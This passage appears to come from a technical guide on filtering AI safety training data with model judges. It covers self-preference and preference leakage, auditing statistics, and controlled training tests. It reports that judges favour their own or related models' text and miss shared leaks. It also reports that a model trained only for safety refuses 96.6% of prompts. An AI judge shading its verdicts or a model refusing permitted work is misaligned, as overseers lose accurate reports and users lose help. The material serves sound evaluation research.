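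Calibration affects how many cases people have to review. Pham and colleagues trained a small classifier to match its confidence to how reliably it labelled the same case in different formats, such as a single prompt, a conversation or a record of an AI agent at work. The training penalised overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. On three test sets with unfamiliar formats or policies, the classifier decided 73% to 78% of cases and left the rest for review. A version without the calibration training had a higher F1 on the cases it decided, but it decided only 34% to 42%. If the average rates held for 10,000 candidates, people would have to review about 2,400 with the calibration training and 6,100 without it.

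The band should be wide enough to cover score changes caused by wording alone. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a response changed guard models' scores even when the meaning stayed the same, and that smaller models were less consistent. A developer can paraphrase some labelled examples, measure how far the scores typically move, and extend the band at least that far on each side of the cut-off.

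A developer with several judges can instead have people review the examples on which the judges disagree. This works with judges that give only a verdict, and it is easy to explain to reviewers. But people never see a bad example that every judge accepts, and Kohli's results suggest that such examples are far more common than the judges' separate error rates imply. Reviewers should therefore spend some of their time on a random sample of the examples that all the judges accepted.

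## When the judge is the generator or a relative of it

A generator and a judge are especially likely to share mistakes when they are the same model or close relatives. Developers often use such pairs anyway, because the strongest available model is an obvious choice for both jobs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, calls it a conflict of interest when a model or a close relative evaluates safety-filtered versions of itself. It is harder to establish whether this conflict puts bad examples into a training set, since a judge can have good reasons for approving its own text.

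### Measuring self-preference in a filter

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own or a related model's text higher than equally good text from other sources. A developer can measure it in a filter by taking the share of its own text that the judge accepts and subtracting the share it accepts of another model's text that people rated as equally good.

The developer should calculate this gap separately for good and bad examples. Suppose the filter from the earlier examples accepts 90% of good candidates and 20% of bad ones when another model wrote them. The table shows two ways it might be more lenient towards its own text, again with 9,500 good candidates and 500 bad ones. The numbers are illustrative.

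| Text being judged | Good accepted | Bad accepted | All accepted | Bad share of the kept set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model's | 90% | 20% | 86.5% | 1.2% |
| Its own, lenient only towards good examples | 96% | 20% | 92.2% | 1.1% |
| Its own, lenient only towards bad examples | 90% | 40% | 87.5% | 2.3% |

A judge that is lenient only towards good examples keeps 570 more of them and no more bad ones, although in a dataset from several generators its own style would be overrepresented. Leniency towards bad examples doubles the number of bad examples kept, from 100 to 200, but raises the overall acceptance rate by only one percentage point, compared with 5.7 points for leniency towards good examples. A developer who compared only overall rates would therefore worry more about the judge that does less harm.

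The gap for bad examples also takes more labelling to measure. A developer needs about 80 bad examples from each generator to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 40%. If 5% of candidates are bad, the developer would have to label about 1,600 random candidates from each generator to find that many.

### Bias, blind spots and better answers

A judge may accept a lot of its own text because it writes better responses, which people would also accept more often. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) accounts for this by subtracting a reference score, which stands in for the response's true quality, from the score the judge gives its own response. If the judge gives itself 8.5 and the reference score is 8, the bias is 0.5.

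A blind spot can look like self-preference. Suppose a model treats troubleshooting advice as less dangerous than instructions, even when it is just as dangerous. The model will include such advice in the examples it generates and accept it when judging. It would accept the same advice from any other model, so it isn't favouring itself. But if other models make this mistake less often, the judge will accept a larger share of its own bad examples than of theirs.

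To separate the two, the developer has to compare similar mistakes. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) defines self-preference as how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. The comparison matters because a model is often bad at judging any answer to a question it answers badly itself. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 40% of its own bad responses and 35% of equally bad responses to the same prompts from a comparable model. Self-preference then accounts for only five of the 40 percentage points.

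The distinction affects which remedy to choose. Rewriting a response in another style might stop a judge from favouring it, but the new version would still contain the troubleshooting advice, and a judge with a blind spot would still miss it.

### Why a judge might favour its own text

An early explanation was that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found in 2024 that models could identify their own text better than chance, and that models better at this favoured their own text more strongly.

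Later that year, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text to which they assign high probability, whether or not they generated it. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model, as it did in the ThinkSafe experiments.

If familiarity is the cause, the bias should extend to related models and to conventional phrases that are probable under every model, which could include stock refusals. A developer whose judge has open weights can test this explanation with the method in *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which measures how much the preference for related models changes after controlling for each response's probability under the judge.

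### Newer tests that control for quality

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found self-preference in all eight judges it tested on medical answers. It compared the rank each judge gave its own model's answer with the average rank from the other judges. On one set of specialist questions, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher on average than the other judges did. The bias persisted with and without a grading rubric. It also didn't depend on being told which model had written each answer, since giving the judges that information reduced the bias by only 0.094 positions.

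The outside judges control for quality only to the extent that they judge it correctly. A model with unusual but sound criteria for a good medical answer would write answers that meet those criteria and then rank them first, even if it had no bias towards its own answers.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no positive self-preference after adjusting for quality and excluding two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. Ten judges rated selections made by models, and the raw scores suggested self-preference. But the judge that appeared to favor itself most, Kimi K2.6, had also made selections that nearly every other judge rated highly. An analysis of all ten judges also found no significant effect on average, though individual judges varied a lot.

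*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found strong self-preference biases in opposite directions that averaged out to near zero. Twenty models answered 100 general questions. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the twenty, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points.

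Each model then chose between its own answer and an equally good one from another model. It saw every pair in both orders, and was counted as preferring its own answer only if it picked that answer both times. For a baseline, Yang and colleagues gave the same judge pairs of answers it hadn't written, designated one answer in each pair in advance, and measured how often the judge picked that answer both times. Self-preference is the difference between the two rates. Subtracting the baseline keeps a judge from scoring higher just because it is more decisive or less swayed by order.

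| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the designated answer from another model | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Eight of the twenty judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly disfavoured them, and three did neither. If Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias carried over to a filter, the filter would probably err by discarding good examples rather than by keeping bad ones. The two DeepSeek versions differ by 20 points, so a developer who upgrades a judge can't assume that an old measurement still holds.

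Being good at judging didn't prevent the bias. Thirteen judges picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large. Of these, six favoured their own answers by more than eight points and four disfavoured them by more than eight.

The weak point is the definition of equal quality. GPT-5-Chat's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the scoring models 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be a correct preference for a slightly better answer.

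*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reports the most worrying result for filtering. It used questions with objectively correct answers and found that capable models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But when a model's own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to choose their own. A strong generator makes fewer mistakes, but it may approve a larger share of them. For example, a generator that is wrong 2% of the time and accepts half of its mistakes lets through as many bad examples as one that is wrong 5% of the time and accepts a fifth of them.

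### When the judge's relative trained the model

A judge can also favour a model that learned from its own or a related model's text. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, named this effect, which has nothing to do with leaks of harmful content. They distinguish three relations between the judge and the model that wrote the training data:

- **Same model:** one model does both jobs.
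- **Inheritance:** a developer made one of them by fine-tuning the other or by training on its output.
- **Same family:** they are versions or sizes of one product line, such as GPT, with similar designs and overlapping training data.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 general prompts. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used versions without instruction training because that training might have included text from other models. The fine-tuned "students" then answered questions from the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmarks, and the three original models judged which student's answer was better.

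The preference leakage score compares how two judges treat the same student. If *w* is the win rate a student gets from its own teacher and *v* the win rate it gets from the other judge, its score is

(*w* − *m*) / *m*, where *m* = (*w* + *v*) / 2

If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its teacher judges and 40% when the other model does, its score is 20%. The researchers average the scores of the two students in a pair.

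| Teachers, who also judged | Mistral students | Qwen students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both pairs with a large effect include Gemini, and the effect is close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The score measures how far two judges disagree, so GPT-4o and Llama may have similar preferences. A score near zero doesn't show that either of them rates its student as people would.

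To compare the three relations, Li, Sun and colleagues used only the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Relation between judge and data generator | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts in both rounds of training | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts in the second round | 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

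In the inheritance case, a student trained on the judge's text wrote the training data for a new student. The bias was almost as strong after this extra step. Something similar happens when a developer filters examples in rounds, training each generator on the previous generator's examples and keeping the same judge.

The same-family tests replaced the original judges with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and then with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The older pair's low score might be partly due to weaker judging, since a judge that chooses more randomly shows a less consistent preference.

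The bias also grew with the share of training data that came from the judge's relative, with no clear level below which it disappeared. The smallest students showed the most bias. Questions with definite answers, such as maths problems, produced the least, and open-ended ones such as writing and programming usually produced more. The training method also had a large effect. Fine-tuning on the generator's text gave a score of 23.6%, while direct preference optimization, in which the generator only chose between pairs of responses, gave 5.2%. Showing the student a few examples in its prompt, without training, gave −2.7%.

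The judges didn't need to recognise their students' work. When asked whether their own student had written a response, even the best judge was right only 53.2% of the time, little better than guessing. Yet a small text classifier identified which of three students had written a response 82.4% of the time. The teachers had evidently left traces in their students' writing, and the judges seem to have responded to those traces without being able to identify them. This fits the familiarity explanation better than the recognition one.

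### How little of this concerns safety filters

Nearly all of this evidence comes from judges choosing or ranking answers to general, factual or medical questions. A safety filter usually judges each response separately, so it can accept every candidate or none. A slight preference can decide a close comparison without moving either response across a filter's cut-off. In filtering, such a preference would matter mostly for examples near the cut-off and for best-of-*n* selection, where the judge compares responses.

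Self-preference has a larger effect on open-ended questions, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that it would be weakest for obvious cases and strongest for safe completions, where the judge has to decide how much detail is too much.

Safety researchers have mostly treated the problem as a possible complication. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant noted that in a small portion of their safety comparisons, the judge assessed a model from its own family, such as GPT-4o assessing GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that this could have affected their results.

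*MHSafeEval* (2026), which measures how safely models act as mental health counsellors, comes closer to a direct test because its judges assessed each turn for harm. GPT-4o-mini was the original judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then judged every turn again. The two agreed on 60.3% of turns by a GPT-3.5 counsellor and 61.9% of those by a Gemini 2.5 counsellor. The researchers reasoned that self-preference would produce more agreement on OpenAI's models, so they concluded that it wasn't driving the verdicts.

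The test can't support a strong conclusion, because the rate of agreement between two judges doesn't show which one is more lenient. If GPT-4o-mini were lenient towards GPT-3.5 and Gemini weren't, we would expect the two to agree less about GPT-3.5, not more. A better test would compare how often each judge calls each family's turns harmful. Also, for five of the eight counsellors, the judges' agreement was indistinguishable from 50%, so at least one judge was too unreliable for a subtle bias to show.

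### The case for letting a model judge itself

Having a generator judge its own response takes very little extra compute, because it has already processed the prompt and the response. If the generator is a strong model, it may also be the best judge available.

Anthropic uses self-judging at scale to detect misuse of its Claude models. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses. Claude then reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, the priority for human review, whether Claude refused, and what led to the assessment.

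On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Zhang and colleagues also report that since June, self-assessment has found large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

This is good evidence that a model can usefully assess its own conversations, but weaker evidence for filtering training examples. The system looks for users with harmful aims, so the model mostly assesses the user's request rather than its own answer. The standard is also another model's verdict, so harm that both models overlook doesn't count as a miss.

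According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！* (2026), a Chinese news report on the system, Claude learned to make these assessments from examples written by the stronger Claude Mythos Preview and was later rewarded for matching that model's priority scores. If the classifier used for comparison was also a Claude model, some of the agreement would be imitation. In a test the report describes, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or fraud from the training data, and the system still caught most such cases. This makes it less likely that the system was only imitating Mythos Preview's examples.

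A filter could sensibly trust a generator's rejections of its own responses more than its approvals. The developer can discard responses the generator flags as harmful or send them for review, but an outside judge should still check those the generator approves. This check matters most for jailbreak prompts, because the text that led the model to write a harmful response is still in its context when it assesses that response.

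### Choosing a judge from another family

The most common advice is to use an unrelated judge, or a panel from several families, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* recommends. The lower scores for more distant relatives in *Preference Leakage* support this. Other ThinkSafe-style pipelines pair a model's own responses with an outside classifier. But an unrelated judge can still share many of the generator's errors, as the experiments with panels showed.

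An unrelated judge can be a worse filter than a related one. Suppose a related judge accepts 25% of a generator's bad examples, including five percentage points due to self-preference, while a weaker, unrelated judge accepts 35%. The related judge is still the better filter because it accepts a smaller total share of the bad examples, whatever the cause.

### Crossing generators with judges

A developer who has two models that can both generate and judge can have each one judge both models' responses and compare the results with human labels. These invented figures show the share of bad examples that each judge accepts.

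| | Bad examples from A | Bad examples from B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40% | 20% |
| Judge B | 30% | 25% |

Both judges accept more bad examples from A than from B, so A's mistakes may be harder to spot. The gap is 20 points for judge A and five for judge B. That 15-point difference could come from A favouring its own text, B favouring its own, or both. A third, unrelated judge would help to settle this. If its gap is also about five points, A favouring its own text is the likelier explanation.

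Having each model judge the other's responses can also help. In this example, it cuts the share of bad examples accepted from 40% to 30% for A and from 25% to 20% for B.

### Rewriting, narrower questions and calibration

Rewriting responses before judging them is meant to remove the style that a judge favours. Li, Sun and colleagues had a Qwen model neutralise the style, format or wording of the students' answers. Removing style reduced the score between the GPT and Gemini judges from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing format reduced it to 9.8%. Between Llama and Gemini, the score fell less, from 18.8% to about 14.5% with either change.

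A separate test used comparisons that people had already labelled, in which one response came from a model, such as Vicuna, trained on output from GPT-4 or a related model. It measured error bias, which is how often the judge wrongly prefers the related model's response minus how often it wrongly prefers the other one. Zero means that the judge's mistakes favour neither side.

| Method | Error bias |
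|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Different prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the responses | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Paraphrasing didn't help here. The human-labelled test deserves more weight, because the earlier score measures only whether two judges become more alike. Rewriting is also risky in a safety filter because the rewriting model may soften or omit a dangerous detail. The judge would then approve a harmless version while the harmful original goes into the training set.

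Having the judge reason before its verdict has produced mixed results. It reduced error bias slightly in this test, and *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Yang and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes increased the bias.

They had more success with narrower questions. Their judges chose the better of two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five choices decided the winner. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased judges, without making them noticeably worse at recognising clearly better answers. Self-preference fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat, so it must have fallen much less in the other three. A filter could ask similarly narrow questions about a single response, but self-preference persisted in the medical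 study even with a rubric, which is a reason not to rely on narrow questions alone.

Contextual calibration, the most effective method in the table, uses a separate set of examples to estimate a judge's bias and then corrects its verdicts. The simplest equivalent for a filter is a separate cut-off for each generator. If a judge accepts 20% of other models' bad examples and 40% of its own, the developer can tighten the cut-off for the judge's own text until that rate also falls to 20%. This requires enough human labels to estimate both rates, and it will reject more good examples. It does little for a blind spot, because bad examples that the judge confidently scores as safe will pass almost any cut-off.

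### Hidden kinship

A developer can choose a related judge without knowing it. Model names don't reliably show which models are related. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, for instance, is a Qwen model trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, so it has relatives in both families. Most developers don't disclose their training data in enough detail to rule out other connections.

A moderation classifier can be related to a generator through its training labels as well as its base model. GPT-4 helped label WildGuard's training data, so a developer who uses WildGuard to filter a GPT model's responses is using a classifier that learned partly from the generator's model family.

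The closest evidence on classifiers trained on labels from a relative of the generator is the direct preference optimization test in *Preference Leakage*, where the generator supplied choices rather than text and the leakage score was only 5.2%. A model's labels therefore probably pass on less of its stylistic preferences than its writing does. But labels can pass on its blind spots directly. If the labelling model marks troubleshooting advice as harmless, the classifier learns to accept that advice, and a generator from the same family is likely to write it.

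The developer can check for this by having the generator judge the same examples as the classifier and counting the bad ones that both miss. Suppose each misses 20 of 100 bad examples, and 15 of those are the same. The classifier then catches only five of the bad examples the generator misses, so it adds little to the generator's own judgment. An unrelated classifier that misses 25 but shares only seven of those misses with the generator would be a better second check, because it would catch 13 of the generator's 20 misses.

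## Auditing the filtered data and testing the model trained on it

To test whether a filter works, people have to read a sample of its decisions, and the developer has to compare a model trained on the filtered data with models trained on alternative datasets. Agreement among models can't show that the filter works, because they may all approve the same bad examples.

### Sampling kept and rejected examples

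The audit begins with two random samples, one of kept examples and one of rejected ones. In the running example, the filter kept 8,650 of 10,000 candidates and rejected 1,350, so a single random sample of 400 would include only about 54 rejects. Drawing 300 kept examples and 100 rejected ones takes the same amount of reading and gives a better view of the false rejects.

The estimate then weights each sample by the size of the group it came from. Suppose people find 3 bad examples among the 300 kept and 30 among the 100 rejected. That suggests about 87 bad examples in the whole kept set and 405 among all the rejects, or 4.9% of all candidates. The filter would then have caught 82% of the bad examples. That 82% is very uncertain because it depends on just three bad examples found in the kept sample. The true number in the kept set could plausibly be from 18 to 250, which would put the share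 caught between 62% and 96%.

The developer should give raters the policy but remove the scorer's verdict, its score and the generator's name from the samples, and shuffle the samples together before anyone reads them. A rater who knows that the scorer passed an example may read it less carefully, and one who knows that a batch contains only rejected examples may look for reasons to reject them.

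At least two people should label each example independently, and the developer should report how often they agree. Raters can agree on most of the kept set just because nearly every example in it is good, so the developer should also report Krippendorff's alpha and the number of bad examples that both raters found.

The last step is to break the results down by harm category, response type and generator, because a scorer can do well overall and still consistently get one type of response wrong. For example, the judge in *Refuse without Refusal* counts some partial refusals as compliance, but it was right on 118 of 120 hand-labelled responses, split evenly between refusals and compliance.

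Different sources can also fail in opposite ways, which a single error rate for the combined data would hide. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check two public datasets that pair a "chosen" response with a "rejected" one. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the judge found 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe, since "chosen" meant only the safer of the two. In HH-RLHF, it found 87.2% of the rejected responses safe, since people had rejected them for being less helpful.

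### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the raters find no leaks in 300 kept examples. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of drawing 300 examples without a leak is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend that surgeons who have seen no complications in *n* operations use 3/*n* as a shortcut for the upper limit when *n* is above 30.

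An upper limit of 1% on the leak rate still allows nearly 1,000 leaks in a set of 100,000 examples. To lower the limit to 0.1%, raters would have to read 3,000 examples and find no leaks, which would take 50 hours at a minute each. If they find one leak in 300 examples, the limit rises to 1.6%, and if they find two, it rises to 2.1%.

The limit for each category is much weaker than the overall one. If 300 examples are spread evenly over ten harm categories, a category with no leaks among its 30 examples could still have a leak rate of 10%. It makes sense to read more examples from the categories where a leak would do the most damage, then correct the overall estimate for the uneven sampling.

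The calculation also assumes that the raters recognise every leak. If they recognise only 80% of them, the upper limit becomes 1.25%. The developer can estimate the raters' recognition rate by mixing examples from a test set of known leaks into the sample and counting how many they catch.

### Estimating the share of bad candidates from the flagged share

A developer may want to know how much of a newly generated batch is bad without another round of labelling. The share the scorer flags does not measure this, because it includes false alarms and leaves out the bad examples the scorer missed.

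Let *t* be the true share of bad candidates and *r* the share that the scorer flags. Sensitivity is the share of bad examples that it flags, and specificity is the share of good examples that it passes. The flagged share is then

*r* = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

Solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*r* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the running example, the scorer has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and it flags 13.5% of candidates. The formula correctly gives 0.035 / 0.70, or 5%. Of the 13.5 candidates flagged in every 100, 9.5 are false alarms.

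Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. The paper adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the scorer's measured error rates and the flagged share. The interval can be very wide. If the developer estimated sensitivity from 200 bad examples and specificity from 200 good ones, the 95% interval for the 5% estimate would run from zero to about 10%.

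Most of that uncertainty comes from specificity, because good candidates are so common that a small change in the false-alarm rate greatly changes the estimated share of bad ones. With a specificity of 92% instead of 90%, the same flagged share would imply that 7.6% of candidates were bad, and with 88%, only 2.2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labeling a small pilot first, such as ten examples of each kind, and using the results to decide which kind to label more of. Here, most of the additional labels would go to good examples.

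Labelling a random sample is often better than using the formula. If people labelled 400 random candidates from the new batch, a simple count would give 5%, plus or minus about two percentage points. The correction is useful mainly when a developer already has reliable error rates for the scorer and can't pay people to label a sample from each new batch.

The formula fails when the scorer is close to guessing. At 50% sensitivity and 50% specificity, the denominator is zero and the flagged share doesn't depend on *t*. With both at 55%, a one-point error in the flagged share moves the estimate by ten points. The estimate can also be negative. If the scorer flagged only 8% of a batch, the running example's error rates would give −2.9%. A result well below zero usually means that the error rates don't fit the new batch. The margin of error also requires the labelled sample and the new batch to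 be independent, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) states.

A scorer's error rates measured on one generator's text may be wrong for another's. Suppose 5% of each of two generators' candidates are bad, and the scorer has a specificity of 90% on the first generator's text and 85% on the second's. Using the first generator's error rates for both would give an estimate of 11.8% bad for the second, more than twice its true share.

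Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found larger differences than this when judges marked answers to exam questions. He summarises a judge's quality as *J*, the formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confident but wrong result that put the less accurate model ahead. These weren't safety judgments, but a developer choosing between generators should also measure the scorer's errors separately on each.

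### Why agreement between two models is weak validation

Human labels are expensive, so developers sometimes check a judge against a second model instead. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), for example, describes training an agent to delegate parts of a task to other agents and give each one access only to the files and tools it needs. GLM-5.2 generated 4,413 records of such work, then judged them and kept the 2,871 that met every criterion. GPT-6 Sol judged a random 100 of the unfiltered records under the same criteria, and the two models agreed on 91.

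This result is a useful measure of how much the choice of judge matters. At the same rate of disagreement, replacing GLM-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol would change about 400 of the 4,413 decisions. The developers also take the result as support for using model judges as filters, but the evidence isn't strong enough for that conclusion.

Exactly one model was wrong on each of the nine records where they disagreed, but both could be wrong on any of the other 91. With the same 91% agreement rate, GLM-5.2's accuracy would be between 91% and 100% if the models shared no mistakes, and between 71% and 80% if they made the same mistake on 20 records.

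Judges would also agree on some records by chance. Two judges that each accepted 65% of the records at random would agree on about 55 of 100. Models also tend to err on the same examples, as the experiments with panels showed. On the items that all nine judges in Kohli's panel got wrong, about half of the mistakes were seeing a contradiction where people saw none.

A small amount of human labelling would have made the 91% agreement rate far more informative. People could have read the nine disagreements and a random sample of the agreements to estimate how many mistakes the two models shared.

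### A fair test of whether filtering helped

An audit finds only the examples that people recognise as bad, and some harmful training data looks harmless. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces unsafe behaviour to individual training examples by comparing gradients, the directions in which each example would push the model's weights. When models became broadly harmful after training on insecure code, this method separated the insecure examples from closely matched secure ones with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.865. A reader looking only for harmful text might approve most of the insecure examples. The developer therefore also has to train models and compare how they behave.

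The comparison needs several versions of the training data. The example sizes again come from the running example.

| Version | Examples | What comparing it with the filtered version shows |
|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | Whether the training helped at all |
| Filtered | 8,650 | |
| Unfiltered, same prompts | 8,650 | Whether the filter chose better responses |
| Randomly thinned | 8,650 | Whether the whole filter helped, including its effect on which prompts remain |
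| Everything | 10,000 | Whether removing examples was better than keeping them all |

The unfiltered version on the same prompts needs a new, unchecked response from the generator for each prompt, because reusing the responses that passed the filter would make it identical to the filtered version. The randomly thinned version starts from all the candidates and drops 1,350 at random, so it keeps some of the difficult prompts that the filter removed. If the filtered data beats the same-prompt version but not the thinned one, coverage loss is the likely reason.

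All versions should have the same starting model and training settings. When Yuan and colleagues compared refusal training with safe-completion training, their two models shared the same architecture, pretraining data and training recipe, and differed only in the kind of safety training.

The developer should then measure three things for each trained model: how often it complies with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, and how well it does on tests of general ability. The developer should also repeat the training with several random seeds, since a small difference can come from chance. On 500 harmful prompts, two models that comply about 10% of the time would have to differ by nearly four percentage points for sampling error alone to be an unlikely explanation.

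An evaluation that leaves out the starting model can make a filter look better than it is. *DataShield* (2026) scored ordinary instruction data for its risk of weakening safety, removed the riskiest 20%, and trained on the rest. On one test, Llama 3's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful response, rose from 12.75% before this training to 60.00% after training on one of the filtered sets. Filtering may still have been better than not filtering, but the model was much less safe after training than before.

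*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes safety training on 40,000 WildJailbreak examples and on subsets chosen by keywords, by Llama Guard and by a new method. The 700 examples chosen by the new method made the model about as safe as the full set did, with an attack success rate of 1.0–2.5%. This suggests that most of the 40,000 examples were unnecessary, but one would also need to train on a random 700 to find out how much the choice of examples mattered. STAR-1 compared top-rated and medium-rated examples in sets of 1,000 each, so its comparison was better controlled in this respect.

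*From Procedures to Permissions* compares the filtered records with randomly selected ones. This comparison is much better evidence for the filter than the agreement with GPT-6 Sol. The developers trained a Qwen3.5 model on each set and tested it on a benchmark of delegated work. Precision here means the share of granted permissions that the task called for.

| Training data | Tasks completed | Precision of tool permissions | Precision of file permissions |
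|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 59.9% | 35.4% |
| Randomly selected records | 49.2% | 57.7% | 30.5% |
| Records that passed the judge | 56.6% | 73.3% | 59.5% |

Training on the unfiltered data made the model worse at granting permissions than it was before training. The data taught agents to delegate work rather than to handle dangerous requests, so the gain from filtering may not be the same size for safety examples. The benchmark used its own measures, so the gain can't simply reflect GLM-5.2's preferences as a judge.

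### Why the filter should not be the examiner

If the scorer used to filter training examples misses a certain kind of leak, the trained model may learn to produce it, and the same scorer will miss it again in the test. Suppose training cuts plain harmful answers from 20% of responses to 5% but teaches the model to leak in another 10%. A scorer that misses those leaks would show a fall from 20% to 5%, when the true rate of harmful responses is 15%. Some of the results for ThinkSafe and *Safety for Whom?* carry this risk, because one classifier both filtered the data and graded the model.

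The Qwen3Guard Technical Report describes a way to avoid this problem, which affects reinforcement learning as well as filtering. The guard supplied rewards for training a small model, Qwen3-4B. One version of the model earned a reward whenever the guard judged both its reasoning and its answer safe. A second, hybrid version also earned points for helpfulness from a separate reward model, with a penalty for refusing and a larger one for unsafe text.

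Two other models then judged the responses to test prompts from WildJailbreak, 2,000 harmful and 210 benign. One was the much larger Qwen3-235B and the other was WildGuard, which also counted refusals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these results for the model's mode without written reasoning:

| Model | Safe, judged by Qwen3-235B | Safe, judged by WildGuard | Refusals | Win rate on general prompts | Science questions correct |
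|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% | 9.5% | 41.7% |
| Safety reward only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% | 8.5% | 42.0% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% | 10.7% | 40.8% |

The model that refuses almost everything scores best on safety. Its general ability barely changed, so only the refusal rate shows that it would be useless. The report gives a single refusal rate that doesn't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so it is hard to say how much of the original 12.9% was over-refusal.

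Qwen3-235B and WildGuard gave the hybrid model safety scores nearly 12 points apart. Their estimates of the improvement were closer, at 39.0 and 33.4 points respectively. With written reasoning turned on, the gains were 39.6 and 38.4 points, but the share of science questions answered correctly fell from 55.9% to 51.2%. A developer can therefore be more confident that the hybrid training made the model safer than about how safe it became.

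Qwen3-235B also isn't a fully independent judge, because a version of it helped label Qwen3Guard's training data. WildGuard comes from another organisation, but refusal wording can skew its judgments. Human labels on a few hundred of the trained model's responses would help show which judge was more accurate.

### How many bad examples a training set can hold

An audit might show that at most 1% of the examples in a dataset leak, but nobody has established whether 1% is low enough. The closest experiments mixed good and bad examples in known proportions, but none varied the share of refusals or safe completions that leak in a generated safety dataset.

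*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) has the clearest design. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied only the share that was bad. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad example starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Emergent misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, but with insecure code the share had to reach 75%.

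When only 5% of the data was bad, the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test, but an internal feature that the researchers associate with a "toxic persona" became noticeably more active. Such a test can therefore miss an early change. The researchers also warn that keeping bad data below 25% isn't necessarily safe, because other work has altered models with much smaller shares.

These thresholds are probably too generous for leaks, because the test measured only whether bad behaviour spread to other subjects. A developer also needs to know whether the model repeats the behaviour on the subject it was trained on. A model could easily learn to leak in answers about weapons without becoming harmful in general.

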